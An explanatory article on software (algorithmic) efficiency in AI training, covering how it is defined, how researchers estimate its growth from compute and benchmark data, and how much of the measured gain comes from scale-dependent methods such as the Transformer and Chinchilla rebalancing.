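# Software efficiency in AI: how research labour and experiment compute drive algorithmic progress

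## What is software efficiency, and what goes into improving it?

Software efficiency is how much performance an AI developer gets from each unit of training computation. Researchers often call it algorithmic efficiency and write it as A. It rises when researchers find better algorithms, training methods or data, so that a new model can match an old one with a fraction of the computation. To find these improvements, researchers have mostly used their own working time and the computer time on which they test ideas. Forecasters of AI progress disagree about how much each resource contributes and whether more of one can make up for too little of the other. This question has become more pressing now that AI models do part of the research.

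### Training compute and performance

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, over a large body of data. *Training compute* (T) is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. For a language model, T is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses this rule. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Radar Digital's account of figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared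 Kaplan.

With the same algorithms and the same kind of data, more training compute generally gives a better model. GPT-3 was essentially a larger version of GPT-2, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out, but it could write working computer code, while GPT-2 mostly produced babble. Training the same kind of model at many sizes and plotting performance against training compute gives a rising curve.

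Any figure for software efficiency depends on which measure of capability is chosen for the vertical axis. One common option is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models on this measure or its equivalent, perplexity. But pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests.

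Suppose researchers find a better way to filter training data or encode word order. Anson Ho, in a 2026 newsletter for the research group Epoch AI, describes the effect as a shift of the whole curve to the left, meaning the model reaches every level of performance with less compute. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the efficiency gain. The new curve is also higher at any given amount of compute, so a developer who uses as much compute as before gets a better model.

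Software efficiency (S) turns the horizontal distance into a number. Pick a level of performance and a base year, and then

S = (training compute for that performance in the base year) ÷ (training compute for it now).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on GPT-2 (2019). The training needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so with 2019 as the base year, S in 2026 is 700.

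Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by the resources they need to reach a fixed result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied the same test to the compute used to train neural networks. Machine-learning researchers at the time usually reported progress as gains in accuracy, which are hard to compare. For example, a rise from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is far more impressive than a rise from 89 to 94 percent, though both are five points. Compute is easier to compare because it is measured in the same unit for every task. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a newer design, EfficientNet, could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations.

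Using a single value of S is a simplification, because it treats the new curve as parallel to the old one. If the new curve is steeper, big training runs gain more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments showing this pattern for some important design changes.

### Effective compute

Better software and more training compute both improve a model. *Effective compute* combines them into one quantity, S × T, where S is software efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose software efficiency triples each year. After two years, S has risen from 1 to 9, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP performs like an earlier run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who only wanted to match an earlier run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

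Effective compute rests on a counterfactual, because nobody carries out the larger run with the old software. Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up the models of 2012 until they reached the abilities of 2018, with more compute and parameters, enough extra data and some tuning, but no cleverer ideas. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over those six years, and efficiency at AlexNet's level of accuracy grew 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their work speculative, with good reason, because the 25-fold figure comes from image classification, while the largest runs of the time included systems that played Go and the video game Dota.

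### What counts as software

"Software" has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. Forethought uses it for basically everything except the hardware: a model's architecture, its training algorithm, its data, the many small settings of a training run, and techniques applied after training, such as prompting. The move from LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was software progress. So is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute needed to train the larger model first.

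Software includes training data here because a model can learn much more from one dataset than from another of the same size, and the difference comes from research. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares two public datasets. The first, from 2019, contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The makers of the second, from 2025, trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. In the paper's small training runs, better data raised efficiency more than better model design did.

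Better chips and bigger budgets let a developer perform more operations, so they raise T but not S. Researchers measure efficiency in FLOP rather than dollars because dollar costs also fall when chips improve, cloud providers cut their prices or engineers keep the chips busier. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, cut the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy fell only tenfold over four years.

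That last item does not fit the definition well. An engineer who rewrites low-level code so that the chips spend less time idle has improved the software in the ordinary sense, but the number of operations stays the same, and so does S. New abilities do not fit well either, because they are hard to express as savings of compute. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 for dialogue and adding a simple interface. ChatGPT was useful largely because it could do things that the original GPT-3.5 did poorly.

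### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Running a finished model also takes computation, called inference compute. A model has higher *inference efficiency* if it needs less inference compute to reach the same performance. A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time someone uses it.

Training efficiency and inference efficiency often improve together. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a classifier at AlexNet's level of accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, about as fast as the compute needed to train one. Developers can also trade one kind of efficiency for the other. A small model trained on more data can match a larger model trained on less. The small model takes less compute to run, but more to train than a model with the mix of size and data that minimizes training compute. Patel and Han estimate that leading models are "overtrained" in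 this way by up to 100 times. Counting only training compute therefore understates the efficiency that an overtraining developer's software allows. From here on, software efficiency means training efficiency unless the text mentions inference.

### Labour and compute in research

*Research labour* (L) is the work of the researchers and engineers who look for improvements. For example, Hernandez and Brown noticed that many of their models reached the target accuracy at exactly the 31st pass through the data, when the standard recipe cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by a factor of ten. They replaced the sudden cut with a gradual decline, and the efficiency they measured often rose two- to fourfold. The improvement came from noticing an odd pattern in the results and took almost no computation.

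*Experiment compute* (E) is the compute that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the compute used for a released model's final training run. For example, Hernandez and Brown checked their new settings by training a small network repeatedly, with three starting values for the learning rate and three amounts of decline in that rate. They used the resulting networks only to learn which settings worked best. At a large company, such tests can use far more compute than the final runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that tests used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

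*AI research labour* is research work that AI models do. For example, a coding agent can write the program for a set of test runs, launch them and fix the errors, all of which an engineer would otherwise have done. Running the agent takes inference compute, in addition to the compute its experiments use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide up their compute.

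AI researchers run on chips, which makes research labour and experiment compute less distinct as inputs. A company with a fixed stock of chips must divide them among final training runs, experiments, AI researchers and paying customers. Each chip used to run an AI researcher is unavailable for that researcher's experiments. More efficient inference reduces this tradeoff because the same chips can run more AI researchers.

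### Levels and growth rates

S is the level of software efficiency relative to the base year, and its growth rate is how fast it rises as a proportion of its current level. If every researcher stopped work tomorrow, S would stay the same because the known methods would still work, but its growth rate would drop to zero. Labour and experiment compute therefore affect the level of S only through its growth from year to year.

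People usually quote growth as a yearly multiple, such as 3× a year. The mathematics is easier with the natural logarithm of the multiple, the *log growth rate*:

g = ln(S at the end ÷ S at the start) ÷ number of years.

A quantity that triples each year has a continuously compounded growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10 a year. Its annual increase is 200 percent, not 110 percent. The 700-fold gain at GPT-2's level over seven years is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.94 a year, or roughly 2.5× a year.

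Some studies instead give a doubling time, which equals ln 2 ÷ g. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if developers need half as much compute each year for the same result, better software doubles effective compute every 12 months.

| Yearly multiple | Log growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 20.5 months |
| 2× | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 3× | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
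| 5× | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

Log growth rates are convenient because they add when the quantities multiply. If software efficiency triples in a year and training compute doubles, effective compute rises sixfold, and its log growth rate is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, which is ln 6. Log growth rates also make it simple to compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of the labour and compute used to improve it.

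### Why forecasters model the inputs

The simplest forecast extends the past trend. If efficiency has tripled each year, it will triple next year. This works as long as the causes of the trend continue. AI companies drove this trend by hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues warn that limits on power, capital or the wider economy may slow the growth of compute. Meanwhile, research labour done by AI systems could grow much faster than any company has ever hired people. We can't predict from the past trend alone how either change would affect efficiency growth.

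Trends in this field sometimes break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's record for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both larger training runs and better software lower perplexity, so this does not directly measure S. Still, extrapolating the data up to 2025 would not have predicted the change or explained it.

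The alternative is to model how research inputs produce efficiency. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe the usual starting point, a model from growth economics whose input might be the number of researchers and whose output is software efficiency. If experiment compute is added as an input, a forecaster can hold it constant, multiply labour by ten and calculate the effect on growth in efficiency. The accuracy of the result depends on the equation and the numbers used in it.

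## How fast has software efficiency grown?

In recent years, the training compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has probably fallen several-fold annually, but researchers agree on little beyond that. The error bars on the published estimates that Anson Ho collected for the Epoch AI newsletter range from 1.1× to 300× a year.

Researchers cannot measure software efficiency directly from a finished model, so they estimate it from datasets that record each model's training compute, performance and release date. AI companies often keep training compute secret, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025. Researchers have two main ways of working with such data.

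### Tracking the least compute

Hernandez and Brown used the simpler method in 2020. They fixed performance at the accuracy of AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test images, and looked for the network that matched it with the least compute. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7× a year. Their compute figures are unusually reliable because they trained networks themselves from public code and counted the operations.

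Retraining large language models would cost too much, so later researchers have taken them as their developers released them. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose a test score and list every model that reaches it, with its release date and estimated training compute.
2. Go through the list by date and keep only the models that used less compute than every earlier one.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against release date and fit a straight line.
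4. Read off the slope. If the natural logarithm of compute falls by g a year, software efficiency grows by a factor of e^g a year.

Suppose the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score is 8 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2024, 2 × 10^24 a year later and 5 × 10^23 a year after that. The natural logarithm of this compute falls by 1.39 a year, so efficiency grows 4× a year. Researchers usually repeat this calculation at several scores and take the median.

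The main advantage of this method is that it needs no theory of how performance depends on compute. But it needs enough models at each score, and often there are only a handful. GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, came out a month later and took about a fifth of the compute to train. A line through those two points implies that the compute needed to reach that score falls fivefold a month, or about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year. Ho sets such cases aside as outliers but trusts the method less because of them.

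Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and estimates that software efficiency grew 16× to 60× a year. According to Epoch AI, Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

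Scher calls this quantity catch-up progress. The line at each score starts with the first model to reach it, which may have used more compute than necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result comes mostly from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor efficiency with a great deal of compute. For example, such a developer might reach a score with 4 × 10^25 FLOP when the best software available would have needed 10^25. If another company reaches the same score a year later with 2.5 × 10^24, the line falls 16-fold, but the best available software has improved only fourfold. The 16-fold fall is real, and it matters for estimating how soon a second company can match a frontier model with much less compute, but it exaggerates how fast researchers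 find improvements.

### Fitting a statistical model

The other method is to write an equation that links performance, compute and date, and fit it to all the models at once. In its plainest form the equation is

P = k × ln T + b,

where P is performance, T is training compute, k is the gain in performance when ln T rises by one, and b is the quality of the software. Take two models that perform equally well, one with last year's software (b₁) and one with this year's (b₂). Then k ln T₁ + b₁ = k ln T₂ + b₂, and so

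T₁ ÷ T₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) ÷ k).

This ratio is the year's growth in software efficiency. To find it, a researcher has to estimate k and the yearly rise in b.

Epoch's 2022 study of computer vision fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to image classifiers. It estimated a halving time of nine months, or 2.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months (8× to 1.4× a year). This is faster than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, though their figure lies well inside the interval.

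For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and others collected more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation for pretraining loss in terms of the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D):

loss = floor + p ÷ N^α + q ÷ D^β.

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and p, q, α and β are fitted constants. To represent better software, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially over time. Since T is about 6 × N × D, the growth rate of software efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. The compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months, so software efficiency grew 2.8× a year, which most later writers round to 3×. The original 95 percent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. With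 updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

In this model, every developer has the same software on any given date, though in reality some clearly have better algorithms and data than others. Parker Whitfill argued that this simplification could bias the estimate substantially in either direction. Ho, who had made the simplification, calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that growth might be as much as nine times slower. Dividing the log growth rate of 1.10 by nine gives 0.12, or 1.13× a year.

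The direction of the bias depends on whether the companies with the best software also carry out the largest training runs. If they do, the fit attributes to compute performance that came from their software. The estimate of k is then too high, the estimated rise in b is too low, and efficiency appears to have grown more slowly than it did. If companies with weak software compensate with enormous runs, as people suspect happened with Grok 3, the bias runs the other way.

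Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to estimate k separately. They also dealt with the short life of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Their first equation puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(a × (P − H)).

Here P is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The fit estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65.

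Next, Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly released models. The models within a generation share one training recipe and differ in compute, so a line through them shows the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, excluding distilled models. Software efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

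The estimate depends heavily on twelve Llama models. It is 5× a year for the original LLaMA generation and 4× for Llama 2, but 20× for Llama 3.1, because k is 0.12 for that generation instead of 0.18 or 0.20. Small changes in k have a large effect because k divides the exponent. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low value and trusted it less, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three generations, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year.

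They also repeated the calculation for the models with the best software at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable. In this dataset, the growth estimate rose to 9× a year (range 3× to 40×). Scher's critic had expected that following the most efficient developers would instead lower estimates towards the older figures. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the method differs from Scher's and the ranges overlap heavily.

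### The estimates side by side

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted another statistical model and got 3× a year, with a 95 percent interval from 2× to 40×, according to Epoch AI. These language-model estimates mainly reflect pretraining. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Ho formed this judgement after reading the other estimates and warns that it might change from day to day.

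| Source | What it covers | Growth per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given here |
| Epoch's 2022 vision study | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
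| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× (across Llama generations) |
| Scher, for MIRI | Mostly pretraining, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Some rougher checks also suggest that efficiency grows severalfold each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, Ho estimates that this improvement implies efficiency growth of 2× to 5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 3× figure for pretraining with a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3× from a study of prices.

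The agreement between those three estimates is less impressive than it looks, because the price study measures inference efficiency, which need not grow at the same rate as training efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks what users pay to run a model on a benchmark. To isolate software progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which limits the effect of competition on prices, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices.

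### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread may come from the years that each study covers. In the equation P = k × ln T + b, performance rises because developers use more compute and because b improves. Writing g_T for the log growth rate of training compute and g_S for that of software efficiency,

g_S = (yearly rise in P ÷ k) − g_T.

The term in brackets is the growth rate of effective compute. Frontier models in Ho and colleagues' data gained 0.55 points a year, so with k = 0.168, effective compute grew at a log rate of 3.27 a year. If software efficiency accounts for 1.77 of that, training compute accounts for the other 1.50, which is growth of about 4.5× a year.

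The yearly gain rose from 0.352 points to 0.689 around April 2024. If k stayed the same and training compute grew 4.5× a year throughout, software efficiency grew about 1.8× a year before that date and 13× a year after it. Scher's data come largely from the faster period, while the 3× estimate for pretraining is based on models up to 2023. The 1.8× and 13× rates are only illustrative, because the method that located the change also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated datasets that had none, and nobody has shown that training compute grew steadily.

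The faster period is also when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests, according to a 2025 estimate listed by Epoch AI. Other post-training techniques have each improved efficiency by about 5× to 30×. These gains can't simply be added to the yearly rate, because companies adopt the techniques at irregular intervals and the gains may overlap.

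Poor data on post-training can bias an estimate either way. If a dataset leaves out compute spent on reinforcement learning, g_T is too low and the estimate of software efficiency growth is too high. A study that measures performance by pretraining loss underestimates this growth because it misses the benefits of post-training.

GPT-5 shows how much post-training can raise capability without an increase in total training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 0.56 points higher on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which, with k at 0.168, equals a 28-fold rise in effective compute within half a year. Including or excluding such a pair can greatly change the growth rate estimated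 from a small dataset.

Distillation inflates estimates of efficiency growth. Datasets usually record only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute used to train the large model whose outputs it learned from. DistilBERT took 3 percent of the compute used to train the original BERT, so it would count as a 33-fold gain. The same problem arises when a large model writes training data for a small one. Researchers can exclude models they know were distilled, but companies don't always disclose distillation. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

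Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. If a model improves on the benchmarks but not on similar work, its score overstates the improvement in its software. Ho makes only a small downward correction for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### What if the compute figures are wrong?

In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. In Kaplan's view, total training compute has therefore become a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. A developer might even stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic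 data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Kaplan can see figures that outside researchers cannot, so his statement deserves weight, but it gives no growth rate and Anthropic had a policy interest in the subject. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, notes that the company has campaigned since June 2026 to lower the compute threshold at which safety laws apply. The disclosure supports its case that the present threshold misses capable models. If "dominated" means that software supplied more than half the growth in effective compute, the 6× estimate is consistent with his statement, but only narrowly, since it puts software's share at 54 percent (1.77 out of 3.27).

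The outside estimates may have been several times too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) passed on Anthropic's clarification that the 10^26 FLOP figure includes post-training. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov revised a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models by halving the assumed number of chips and switching to a number format in which each chip performs half as many operations per second. The two changes lower the estimate about fourfold, to roughly 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

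If researchers overestimate the compute of every model by the same factor, measured growth in software efficiency doesn't change, because it depends only on ratios. If they overestimate recent models more than old ones, they understate how far the compute requirement has fallen, and so understate growth. Suppose a study finds that the compute needed for some score fell 36-fold in two years, or 6× a year, but the later model really used a quarter of the assumed compute. The true fall is 144-fold, or 12× a year. Overestimating only the older model's compute would overstate growth.

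The statistical method behaves the same way if k comes from models with reliable compute figures, as the Llama estimates do. If k comes from the faulty figures, the result can change direction. For example, if researchers overstate compute most for the largest runs, compute appears to vary more than it did. The fitted k is then too low, so software efficiency appears to grow faster.

Random errors in compute estimates also matter, because the least-compute method keeps the model with the lowest estimate at each score and so tends to select models whose estimates are too low. As more companies reach a score, the lowest estimate is likely to fall further even if their software is no better.

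Outside estimates have most likely understated software progress for Claude, because the models that Anthropic described are recent. Those models came out in 2026, after the models behind the estimates in the table, so the disclosure doesn't directly correct any of those numbers. But it makes similar errors more plausible for other secretive companies.

### Measurements from late 2026

Patel and Han avoided the problem of unknown compute by training small models themselves. In September 2026 they combined public model designs and public datasets from different years, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data since 2019 raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better model design raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9× a year. Both this rate and the 2.5× a year implied by Cunningham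 and colleagues' 700-fold gain at GPT-2's loss are lower than most estimates for recent frontier models.

Neither figure rules out a much faster rate at the frontier. Patel and Han's runs were ten million times smaller than a 10^26 FLOP run, and some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger runs. Patel and Han also used only published methods and left out post-training.

The frontier companies' data suggest faster progress in 2026, but they don't give a rate of efficiency growth. Cotra and Denain examined an acceleration in OpenAI's record, in which the yearly fall in the logarithm of perplexity increased from 0.022 to 0.156. Converting this into software efficiency would require knowing the compute used in each run and the slope of the scaling curve. According to 机器之心, capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

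A sudden improvement in released models may also reflect older work. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research could take effect at once, and it could then increase compute in quick steps. On this account, researchers may not have been finding improvements any faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that the figures may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, though he doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

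Loss also fell for Anthropic's models, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that software accounts for much of this fall. But the largest models may have used more, as Nesov notes. Nesov guesses that pretraining methods new in 2026 raised effective compute about threefold, which is close to the old yearly rate for pretraining alone.

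## How much of the measured gain came from larger training runs and better data?

Anson Ho's best guess is that software efficiency across all of training grows 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out in 2019, almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the models' designs. Both are Transformers, and although DeepSeek-V3 encodes word order differently and uses only part of its network for each token, changes like these seem too small to explain a millionfold gain.

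Ho offers two explanations for the measured gain. Developers now train on much better data, and some algorithmic improvements save proportionally more compute in larger runs, so their measured benefit grew as companies trained at larger scale. Neither explanation depends on a steady flow of new algorithms.

### Improvements that depend on scale

A *scale-dependent improvement* is a change to algorithms or training whose efficiency gain grows with the training compute used. Suppose one such method saves a factor of 2 in a run of 10^22 FLOP, 4 at 10^23 and 8 at 10^24. If a company uses this method and its runs grow tenfold each year, its efficiency relative to the old method doubles each year, even without further research.

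The measured growth also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the example of training a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs. But they are twice as efficient as ordinary dense Transformers at every scale, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. The baseline would not affect the growth rate if every improvement cut compute by the same factor at all scales.

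Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the history of language-model design. His guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), draws a simpler distinction, between compute-independent and compute-dependent innovations. A compute-independent innovation helps small models and keeps helping, perhaps more strongly, as training runs grow. A compute-dependent one does little for small models, or even harms them, and helps only in large runs. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, is compute-independent. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common. Multi-query attention is compute-dependent because it saves memory, which hardly mattered for the small models on which researchers tried it in 2019 but mattered a great deal once models grew.

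The XLab team added three compute-independent methods to a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured a combined gain of 3.5×. Josephson estimates from the literature that compute-dependent advances gave a gain of 10× to 50× or more, and credits them with perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative total. But nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team could find were the Transformer and its derivatives. The experiments used only one model size, so they could not show how the gains change with scale. One of the three methods, FlashAttention, saves time rather than operations, so part of the 3.5× may not be software efficiency as measured in FLOP.

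Josephson's categories don't quite match the definition of scale dependence. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 in small models and 20 in large ones is strongly scale-dependent, but it falls in Josephson's compute-independent category because it works at small scale.

### Looking for the missing 22,000×

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the measured gain to particular inventions. They started with the eight-month halving time from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which they calculate to be a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

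They first ran ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one component of a system with an older version and measure the damage. Gundlach and colleagues did this to a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retuned the learning rate each time, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The gains were small:

| Newer method | Older method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each attention step | Normalizing after it | 1.87× |
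| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Even these figures overstate the combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the separate gains implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They suspect that an old component fits badly into a modern design and so performs worse there than in its original setting.

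Altogether, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this tiny scale. Multiplying this by other papers' estimates for mixture of experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) gives a total of about 76×. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### LSTMs against Transformers

The researchers next trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

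loss − floor = a × T^(−α).

The floor was 1.9, a is a constant, and α measures how quickly loss falls as training compute rises. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer with older components had an α of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed α.

Setting the two losses equal gives the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute a Transformer needs for the same performance. This ratio grows in proportion to T^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about T^0.39, where T is the Transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in T multiplies the ratio by about 2.4.

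Ho's account of the study uses the slightly different figures from its first version, in which the Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. The advantage rose 4.1-fold as compute rose 30-fold, so the exponent was ln 4.1 ÷ ln 30, or about 0.42. If the same pattern held up to 10^23 FLOP, which is 100 million times more compute than 10^15, the advantage would grow roughly 2,200-fold from its value at 10^15, to about 14,000×. Ho gives a figure of over 20,000×, based on the study's own fitted lines. An extrapolation this long is so sensitive to the exponent that raising it from 0.42 to 0.44 is enough to account for the difference.

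In the revised version, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. Each change has a share of the total on a log scale:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

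Chinchilla rebalancing changed how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Under the older rule, which Kaplan and others proposed in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, the same developer would use about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch as the correction of a mistake. The switch saves little compute in runs of about 10^20 FLOP, where the two rules give similar results, but Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts the efficiency gain at about 7× by 10^23 FLOP.

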